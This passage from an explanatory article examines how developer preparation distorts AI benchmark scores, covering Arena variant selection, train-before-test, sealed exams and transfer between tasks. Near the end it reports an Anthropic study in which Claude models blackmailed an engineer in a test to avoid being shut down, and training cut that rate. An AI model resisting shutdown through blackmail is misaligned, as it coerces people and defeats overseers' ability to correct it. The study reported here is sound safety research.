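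The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 by the agents' lower count. Some of these passes are easy to explain, because some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete programs. But the engineers gave this as the main fault for only about 69 tasks, and the agents for about 30. That leaves at least 36 passes by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents', on tasks with other faults, such as a misleading description or a test for an unstated requirement. The model may have memorized the fix or guessed well, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

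When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, it did not name a successor. It reports results from several outside and internal benchmarks with each release, and has asked for new coding tests that experienced developers write from scratch rather than adapt from old repairs. It had earlier pointed to its GDPval benchmark as a model. Experts write GDPval's professional tasks in private, and trained reviewers grade the results. This approach costs far more than collecting repairs from public projects.

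### A special model for the Arena

Developers can also prepare a model for a test that has no fixed questions. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena's Chatbot Arena. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*.

That version was not the model people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that in these contests the model consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

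LMArena then added the version that Meta had released. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025) quotes a user who found it in 32nd place, and reports Meta's explanation that the experimental version had been tuned for conversation. Because both versions were scored on the same test, difficulty cannot explain the difference. The main problem, however, was a misleading label, because the high score was real but belonged to the experimental version.

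The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist at the time.

Releasing the best of several private variants also raises a score. Chatbot Arena's scores are on a scale where a difference of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

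1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of contests, and a lead of 100 means about 64%. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, picking the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) disputes the 100-point figure and says that the numbers in the original plot are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. The result of any such simulation depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

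Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by entering the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each score was uncertain by roughly 20 points or more in either direction, so even the larger difference may be partly luck. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

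In its defence, the site said it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison replied that this misses the point, because developers can test dozens of models and release the highest scorer. Choosing the best candidate is ordinary product development. The chosen model may really be better, but its winning score will still tend to be too high. A fresh round of voting after the choice would correct most of the error.

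About 7.3% of visitors' prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including close matches. Most prompts were new, so a developer would gain more from learning what visitors tend to ask and prefer than from memorising old prompts.

Singh and colleagues' training experiment suggests that this learning can be specific to the benchmark. The model whose win rate on Arena-style prompts more than doubled went from 66.5% to 65.9% on MMLU. But MMLU is a limited test of general ability because it mostly tests what a model knows, and a short round of fine-tuning on conversations would probably not add much knowledge.

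### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If public benchmarks lose their value because developers prepare for them, private ones should last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this idea. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score too close together to tell apart and are near the highest level that any model has reached.

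Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty of that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, as fractions, and n is the number of questions, then

uncertainty = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−(gap / uncertainty)²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Ordinary statistics would divide by n, but the index uses the square root of n because otherwise the largest benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated.

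The index depends heavily on whether its formula uses the number of questions, n, or the square root of n. Suppose the top model scores 90% and the fifth scores 86% on 400 questions. With the square root, which the researchers chose, the index is 0.86, which they class as high saturation, but with n it would be 0.05, which they class as low. When they switched to n for all 60 benchmarks in the study, only 18.3% stayed in the same one of the five saturation classes, although the benchmarks' order from least to most saturated changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

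By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Saturation tended to be higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with more questions. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks became saturated as often as the whole group, there would be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. So even if none had been, a simple count would not have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The study compared index values, which contain more information than a count, but four benchmarks are still too few to rule out a large benefit from keeping benchmarks private.

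If private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones, secrecy may offer little protection. Developers usually know what kind of questions a private test contains and can train on similar ones. Evaluators also normally have to send the questions to a closed model to test it, so its developer could see them. Akhtar and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which years of work towards a fixed kind of test bring the leading models' scores closer together even if no questions leak. They acknowledge that their data do not establish the cause.

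The gains could instead be real. Models that have mastered a subject will do well on any fair test of it, including tests that developers have not seen. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that models have solved the task.

Their result also does not contradict the longer lag of open-weight models on private tests. Saturation depends on how close the five best models' scores are, while the lag is how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The five best models could score about the same on a private test even if open-weight models were many months behind.

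Evaluators could check whether high scores reflect mastery of the subject or preparation for the benchmark by writing new questions that are equally difficult but in an unfamiliar form. They would give the benchmark and the new questions to the leading models and to older models released before the benchmark existed. On the new questions, the leading models should keep most of their advantage over the older ones if they have mastered the subject, and lose much of it if they have mainly prepared for the benchmark.

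## What happens to rankings when every model gets the same preparation?

Evaluators can give every model the same practice before the test, as an alternative to keeping their questions secret to stop developers from preparing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* because they doubt that anyone can detect or prevent such preparation.

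"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" defines training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. This includes targeted training and less direct methods, such as choosing pretraining text by its effect on benchmark scores. The paper does not treat the practice as cheating. It compares it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

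### The same practice for 56 models

The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark and tested it again. For MMLU, the data were about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through the data three times.

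They wanted to know whether newer models were better or only better prepared. They drew the line at November 2023, because developers' reports from around then begin to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the researchers fitted a regression that allows for it:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

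C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the level of log C below which a model only guesses. r is the score from guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises once log C passes c. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is how many points the newer model should lead by when both used the same computing power.

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead (θ) before fine-tuning | 7 points | 19 points |
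| Newer models' lead (θ) after fine-tuning | small, not significant | small, not significant |
| Average change in a model's rank | 4.8 places | 7.7 places |
| Largest change in a model's rank | 16 places | 21 places |

Older models gained far more from the practice than newer ones, and some that had been guessing made double-digit improvements. Without practice, a model needed about 10²² operations of pretraining to do better than chance on MMLU. After 64,000 practice questions, it needed about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly one-seventeenth as many.

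Two further experiments help explain the newer models' lead. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned some of the older models and kept unchanged copies for comparison. The fine-tuned models outscored the unchanged copies by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. When both groups then got the same further training, the difference disappeared again.

The second experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag are tests of science and common sense that evaluators usually score by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU, and fine-tuning on the MMLU practice data removed this lead. The newer models also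 had no significant lead on MMLU when the researchers scored it without the list of options. Memorised questions can't easily explain this pattern. The newer models had mostly improved at multiple choice, and did not necessarily contain more knowledge.

That evidence covers only multiple-choice tests. The GSM8K result could have another explanation, because 600,000 problems can teach a model real mathematics. The newer models may have learned the same mathematics earlier, in which case fine-tuning let the older ones catch up in a real skill. The experiment shows that extra practice could close the gap, but not whether a skill gained through practice should count as general capability.

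### Do the rankings agree?

If benchmarks disagree about which models are best because the models are unequally prepared, equal preparation should make them agree. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), which first appeared in July 2025, tested this on 24 benchmarks with 61 models from six families. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

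Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. If there are no ties, a tau of τ means that the rankings put a share (1 + τ) / 2 of model pairs in the same order. When every model got the same preparation, the average tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs in the same order rose from 76% to 88%, and disagreements fell by half. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

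Zhang and colleagues also looked for a common ability behind the scores. They used principal component analysis to find the single pattern that explains the most variation between models. This pattern explained 70% of the variation before fine-tuning and 86% afterward (93% among Qwen models alone). Models pretrained with more computing power tend to score higher on it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one underlying factor dominates what they call a model's potential, and that much of the remaining variation in ordinary scores may reflect unequal practice.

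One check suggests that the fine-tuning did not create this order. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well each base model predicted text from 2025, which was too new for it to have seen. This measurement predicted the rankings after fine-tuning well (a tau of 0.78), but less well for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions (0.51).

The common factor probably looks stronger here than it would among today's leading models. The models in the study range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference, and nearly any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Leading models are much closer together. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models. None of the remaining 24 benchmarks tests programming.

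### Tests in 2026, and the problem with code

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applies the same idea with reinforcement learning. The method needs only one question with a known answer to teach the model the form of the task. The model then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and training makes the most common answer more likely, whether or not it is right.

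They gave the same preparation to a mathematical Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. Beforehand, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. Afterward, that lead nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of them. One version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead, so some training does leave an advantage that this kind of preparation can't match.

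Different test settings may account for part of the 27 points, because the scores before preparation came from earlier papers and the scores after it came from Wang and Heckel's own tests. For example, a fine-tuned Llama model fell from a reported 50.0% on a set of 500 problems to 46.3% after the extra training. But its base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, and different settings alone are unlikely to explain why the gap between the two models shrank from 49 points to 6.

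Their method relies on a most common answer, so it doesn't suit programming, as they acknowledge. Thirty-two attempts at a hall of mirrors in Three.js would produce 32 different programs, with no most common answer among them.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tests models on code from Django, the Python project that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Models had to write a missing function, finish a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. Model rankings often changed from one kind of programming task to another, and the gains from fine-tuning on one of the three tasks did not carry over to the other two. The study did not re-rank a large group of models after equal preparation, so it is not a replication of Zhang and colleagues' result. It does suggest that preparation for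 a coding test must match the test closely.

Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining*, went further by retraining 15 small code model designs from scratch on the same data, then fine-tuning each for the same set of tasks. The original models, such as CodeT5 and PLBART, are hard to compare because one learned from 8 million functions and the other from 230 million. Retraining completely removes such differences in earlier training, but nobody could afford to do it for today's large models, and outsiders don't have the designs of most of them.

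### A Three.js example

Suppose Model E's developer has trained it on thousands of Three.js scenes, and Model F has had no such training. An evaluator tests both models, fine-tunes both on the same new collection of scenes, and tests them again. The scores in this example are invented. They are split into the same parts as in the earlier accounting, but without the error term.

| | General ability | Preparation | Score |
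|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, before | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Model F, before | 57 | 1 | 58 |
| Model E, after | 60 | 21 | 81 |
| Model F, after | 57 | 21 | 78 |

E leads by 20 points before the shared training and by 3 after it, so 17 points of its lead came from practice that anyone with the scenes could supply. The remaining 3 points may be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points on a test of 200 scenes marked pass or fail.

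Shared training works only because practice has diminishing returns. If it had added 20 points to each model, the lead would still be 20. If training stopped too early, with E at 80 and F at 70, the evaluator would still overestimate E's extra ability, at 10 points instead of 3. The training therefore has to continue until both scores level off.

A gap can also close because the test has become too easy. To check this, the evaluator could give a much weaker model the same training. If that model also scored 78, the test would no longer separate good models from bad ones.

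The 3DCodeFactory experiment was in effect a small trial of this method, because two Qwen models of different sizes got the same training. The table shows how far the 27-billion-parameter model led the 9-billion-parameter one.

| Benchmark | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderWorld | 45.9 | 12.2 |
| 3DCodeBench | 24.9 | 4.9 |
| P3D-Bench (Three.js) | 19.7 | 14.3 |

The lead on Three.js started at almost the same size as Model E's, but nearly three-quarters of it remained, so the larger model is probably better at this kind of work, not just better practised. The gap on 3DCodeBench may have closed partly because there was little room to score higher, since even the model that both had learned from scored only 73.8. The comparison covers just two models, one from a newer generation, so it is weak evidence about rankings in general.

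### Objections and replies

Many of the models people most want to compare are closed, and outsiders often can't fine-tune closed models. Zhang and colleagues answer that "the problem is with the model provider", and that wider use of their method would give companies a reason to allow fine-tuning. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't help anyone choosing between closed models now.

Another objection is that the method measures what a model could do after more training, while most people use models as they are. In the terms used by LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that uses train-before-test, the choice is between "the weaker student who crammed for the test" and a stronger one who came underprepared. Someone who needs a Three.js scene now should choose the weaker model that has already been trained for the task. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend ordinary testing for models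 that people will use unchanged and their own method for choosing a model to adapt.

It is also doubtful whether a short period of shared training can cancel a long period of earlier practice. The best evidence that it can is the experiment with copies of older models, in which further training removed the advantage. But the earlier practice in that experiment was a single pass through the same data that the researchers used for the adjustment. A developer might have spent months on reinforcement learning with data that no evaluator has. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concede that practice on private data could be hard to correct for.

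Even when training data are available, the choice of data affects scores. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, its score on the same mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. An evaluator could unintentionally favour one developer by picking scenes like those its model had already trained on. Fine-tuning also adds time. For one small model on GSM8K, ordinary testing took 19 minutes and fine-tuning took another 10 hours. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators would need fewer benchmarks, because rankings agree more across benchmarks, and they ask benchmark makers to publish training data along with the test.

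Developers might respond to shared preparation by training even harder. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this as a game in which the evaluator first announces how much shared training every model will get, and each developer then decides how much to add. A higher rank brings a reward but training takes resources, so a developer adds more only if overtaking the next model is worth it. When overtaking takes few resources, some developer always has a reason to do it, and the competition never settles. With enough shared training, there is one stable outcome, in which no developer adds any and the ranking follows ability.

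They estimated how much extra training it would take to change the ranking of five sizes of Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of common sense. With no shared training, 18 extra steps (of eight examples each) would be enough. After 3,000 shared steps, it would take 384,668. Only the rough size of that figure is meaningful, because it is extrapolated far beyond the 3,000 steps they ran. But the reason for the increase is sound. In their fitted curves, the score depends on log(1 + steps), and a model that has already had 3,000 steps would need about 54,000 more to raise that quantity as much as the first 18 steps do. The stronger rival also learns faster, which further increases the number of extra steps needed.

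The proof assumes that when two models have had the same amount of practice, the more capable one scores higher. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that shared training may make it harder to distinguish how well a model generalises from how well it adapts.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, co-wrote the studies led by Dominguez-Olmedo, Zhang and Chen, and has written a new book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, reports that he considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable" and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt, Chen and Zhang point out that older benchmarks, like the speech recognition contests of the 1980s, came with a fixed training set, whereas most benchmarks for language models supply only the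 test. Train-before-test partly restores the older arrangement by giving every model the same preparation.

### A sealed exam

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, March 2026) proposes the opposite remedy, an occasional exam that nobody can prepare for specifically, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most private benchmarks keep only the tasks secret. The organisers of this exam would also keep the kinds of task secret, and would publish everything afterwards.

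The event would begin with a public call for difficult tasks. People who contributed tasks could not enter models in the same round, unless the organisers kept the two roles strictly apart. A committee would choose a varied set, test it for loopholes, encrypt it and publish the encrypted file's digital fingerprint, so that anyone could confirm the tasks had not changed. Developers would know only the rules, such as the answer format and the limits on time and tools. They would have to commit to one version of their model before the organisers opened the tasks.

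The organisers would then run every entry with the same software and settings. Models working alone would compete separately from systems with tools such as search. The organisers might ask some questions twice to catch models that answer inconsistently or that developers have changed during the event. After announcing the results, they would release the tasks and scoring code for others to check.

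Developers who must commit to one version can't gain by entering many variants and publishing the best score, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena. Closed models would be harder to check because they would run on their developers' own servers, where organisers can't see whether a request goes to another model or a hidden tool. Cruz and Aji would therefore report those results separately as less certain. They also warn that a handful of tasks may happen to suit one model, and they report no trial of their proposal.

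Cruz and Aji's sample rules limit an answer to 1,000 characters, which is enough for the Three.js code for the bobbing red ball but not for a game. A much higher limit would allow a game, but developers could infer from the published limit that the exam might include long programs.

A sealed exam can't undo a model's earlier practice. Suppose one of ten equally weighted tasks is a Three.js scene, and Model E leads Model F by 20 points on that task and by 3 points on the other nine. E's overall lead would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.7 points, of which 1.7 come from its Three.js practice. The more varied the exam's tasks are, the more it dilutes the effect of preparing for any one kind.

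| What the user plans to do | Test that fits | Model E's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Make Three.js scenes with the model as it is | Ordinary Three.js benchmark | 20 |
| Fine-tune the model on their own scenes first | Same preparation for both | 3 |
| Give the model varied and unpredictable work | Sealed exam | 4.7 |

The two remedies give similar results here only because F handles unfamiliar tasks nearly as well as E does. With other models, the results could easily differ. Many of the older models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study could only guess on MMLU until they had practised multiple choice. They would have failed a sealed exam in that format, but after training for it they did as well as newer models of similar computing power. If general capability includes doing well on tasks the model wasn't prepared for, a sealed exam comes closer to measuring it. Train-before-test measures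 how good a model could become at a task its owner is willing to train it for.

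## Does training on one kind of task improve performance on others?

In the invented comparison, 18 of Model E's 78 points came from practice with Three.js. If that practice also raised its score on database repair by 9 points, half the benefit transferred, and a buyer can learn something about the model's other programming from the Three.js score, although it still overstates the model's other abilities. If the practice added nothing to the database score, the 18 points reflect only skill with Three.js. Transfer can also be negative, when practice at one task makes a model worse at another. Much of the dispute over benchmarks that developers train for therefore depends on how much transfer there is.

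Researchers measure transfer by training a model on one kind of task, then comparing it on a different kind with a copy that did not get that training. The studies of Three.js training described earlier tested only 3D work and web pages, so the evidence has to come from studies of mathematics, other kinds of programming, and games.

### From mathematics to programming

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy on a larger Qwen model's correct solutions and trained the other by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. This additional training included no programming tasks.

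| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of 4 tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (average of 4 tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The model learned a lot of mathematics from both reinforcement learning and imitation, but reinforcement learning raised its programming score by 11 points, while imitation lowered it by 8. Imitation also more than halved the model's average score on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

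The 55-point gain on the planning test looks too large to come only from planning skills learned on mathematics problems. More likely, the base model had little practice at answering questions and learned to finish an answer in the expected form, much as older models did when they practised multiple choice. The average gain on the other three reasoning tests is about 1 point for imitation and just under 10 for reinforcement learning.

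That test also distorts the Transferability Index, the summary figure that Huan and colleagues propose, so the individual scores are a safer guide. The index is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, got an index of 741% for other reasoning, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. Its index was this high, even though its programming score fell by 6 points, because its planning score rose to more than six times its earlier level while its mathematics improved only slightly.

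Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published reasoning models and found the same advantage for reinforcement learning. They suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model less because the model learns from its own attempts instead of someone else's text. Their measurements of the models' internal activity mostly fit this explanation. But on tasks needing little reasoning, the two methods shifted that activity by almost the same amount (36.9 and 38.2) while the scores differed by 32 points, so something else must also affect the scores.

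If the result holds for graphics code, the method a developer uses to train a model on Three.js matters as much as the amount of training. The 3DCodeFactory models learned by imitation and the WebCatalyst models by reinforcement learning, so the two kinds of training could have different effects on other tasks.

### From one programming language to another

Reinforcement learning on one task does not always improve performance on another, even when the two look nearly identical. In *Parallel-SFT*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on programming-contest problems in one language, then tested the model on such problems in Go, PHP or Ruby. Training in the tested language steadily improved the results, but training in a different one, averaged over ten languages, helped little and sometimes did harm. A sorting method works the same way in Python and Ruby, so most of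 what the model gained must have been specific to the language it trained in.

The researchers then varied the fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on solutions to 3,111 problems, each solved in eight languages. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same number of solutions in the same eight languages, but with each problem solved in only one language, and a third on solutions in a single language. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning in C++ or Python. The first copy transferred best to languages missing from its fine-tuning data. It also represented equivalent programs more similarly internally, which may explain the better transfer.

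Wu and colleagues tested a small model that does not reason at length before answering, and they leave larger ones to future work. Still, the experiment shows that how well training transfers does not depend on the task alone. A developer who wanted Three.js practice to help elsewhere could include the same scenes written for several graphics libraries. Without such examples, models often do worse when they switch tools. *Phase-wise MLLM Tuning for Multi-framework WebUI Code Generation* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that models trained for one web framework can produce more code that fails to compile when people adapt them to another. Training only on Blender programs likewise lowered Three.js scores.

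### Opposite results for coding agents

Shibaev and colleagues tested seven public models that other groups had trained to do well on SWE-bench. The training had raised their reported SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. On the three Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, the models did worse than their untrained versions in 18 of 28 comparisons. Two of them sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The averages for the other five are:

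| Test | Average change |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +25.6 |
| Writing a missing Django function | +2.6 |
| Finishing a half-written Django function | −3.7 |
| Repairing a broken Django function | −3.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.2 |

The decline in repair is the most surprising, since SWE-bench consists of repairs, nearly half of them to Django. But the SWE-bench scores came from agents that worked in many steps with tools, whereas Shibaev and colleagues had each model answer once, without tools. The models may have learned to search a project and test a fix, which they couldn't do in a single answer. So the study is good evidence that SWE-bench training doesn't improve every kind of coding, but weaker evidence that it teaches nothing general.

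Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) got a much more favourable result in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of the tasks the model had to change a real software project, and in the other 700 it had to produce something at the command line. The reward was the share of requested features that passed hidden checks, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

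| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Each benchmark used the same surrounding software before and after training, so the improvement is in the model. The last two Terminal-Bench versions overlap heavily, but when they are counted as one, the combined gain is still very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The gain is also statistically significant on the benchmarks that came out after Mehta and colleagues had collected their training tasks (p = 0.004).

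They attribute the gain to better working habits. In one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed them all. In a SWE-Marathon task to write a program that decompresses files, with no working example supplied, the trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could make its own test files.

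Near misses like the first one were common. The untrained model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the requested features. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a little extra care can therefore produce a large gain. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time, compared with 67% if the probability is 98%. A habit that helps slightly with every requirement would raise scores on many benchmarks.

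One reason for caution is that Surge AI, where all three researchers work, built the training tasks and has an interest in showing that they are useful. The researchers also ran the trained model only once per benchmark, and on SWE-Marathon the number of solved tasks rose from one to five. The training tasks copy the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and all six benchmarks test programming through a command line. As evidence of more distant transfer, Mehta and colleagues cite their group's earlier work, in which training on office tasks with no programming raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

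The two studies differ in so many ways that the cause of the disagreement is uncertain. Kimi is more than thirty times as large as any model Shibaev and colleagues tested, and it could work in steps on its new tests, as it had in training. The training method may matter too. DeepSWE-Preview, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning alone, was the only one of the seven models to improve on most of Shibaev and colleagues' other tests, though only slightly.

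Developers can also choose training tasks that are meant to improve performance on other tasks. For *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke agents' work into small steps, looked for steps that many programming tasks share, and built artificial tasks around them, such as finding the function that a description refers to. Training on these tasks raised a model's score by 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.9 and 5.1 points on two other benchmarks, although the model was not trained on any of the three.

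### Between games, shops and search engines

Outside programming, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in one simulated environment at a time, then tested it in all five: an online shop, a search engine, a Minecraft-style crafting game, a household and a grid world. On average, its score rose by 41 points in the environment where it had trained and by 3 points in the others. For a smaller Qwen model, the gains were 51 and 3 points.

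Transfer was excellent within an environment. Training on easy shopping tasks alone raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Transfer between environments was small and erratic. Training in the grid world cut the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3 but raised the smaller model's from 15.3 to 28.4, and the similarity between the two environments could not have predicted both results.

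*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines which features of a training environment predict transfer to other environments. In early experiments with a Llama model, scores in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the trained one rose. Realism and similar wording predicted transfer poorly. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than training on a household simulation did, although the household tasks look much more like laboratory work. Training transferred better from environments that gave the model more information to sort through and required more planning.

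Four environments are too few to establish that pattern by correlation, so Liu and colleagues also tested part of it directly by adding irrelevant details to what the model saw during training. The task stayed the same, and the model's results in other environments improved. A varied, cluttered Three.js project might therefore transfer better than a clean single-object scene, but this is a guess from experiments in text-based simulations.

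### When only the software changes

A system can also improve on new tasks without any change to the model. *The Trinity* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept Claude Opus 5 fixed and used an automated process to rewrite the model's harness (another name for a scaffold). The process learned from 28 benchmarks, and the researchers then tested the rewritten harness on 18 others.

The headline gains are 34 points on the training benchmarks and 26 on the "unseen" ones. But the system also got five practice attempts at every benchmark, including the unseen ones, and wrote notes for itself before the scored test. A comparison after the first round of improvement separates the two effects:

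| Set-up | 28 training benchmarks | 18 unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 39.1 | 37.5 |
| Improved harness | 57.0 | 47.3 |
| Original harness with practice notes | 58.9 | 48.7 |
| Improved harness with practice notes | 63.8 | 53.5 |

Without notes, the new harness added about 18 points on the training benchmarks and 10 on the others, so more than half the gain carried over. With notes, it added only 5 points on each group, presumably because the notes and the harness help in some of the same ways.

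This is real transfer, and it benefits anyone who uses the whole system, but it is not evidence that practice improves a model's general capability, because the model stayed the same. If a developer changes both the model and its harness and then reports a higher score, outsiders cannot tell which of them improved.

### A parallel from alignment

Researchers who try to make models behave well face a similar problem. A test of agentic misalignment puts a model in a fictional dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude.

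Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. It had mostly improved results on the test itself, which made the test less useful for finding the underlying problem.

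Training on broader material did improve performance on other tasks. One experiment used conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These were quite unlike the test, in which the model itself has to act, but training on them produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in an audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

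The training data had to be good as well as broad. Misbehaviour stayed at 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution. In all these examples, models learned by imitation, so imitation does not always produce narrow results.

The blackmail test is only loosely comparable to a Three.js benchmark because it measures a model's tendencies rather than its coding skill, and a tendency may carry over to other tasks more easily than a skill. But Anthropic's method would suit coding benchmarks well. Anthropic kept a second, different measure out of the training and checked whether the model's results on it changed.

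### Sutskever's two students

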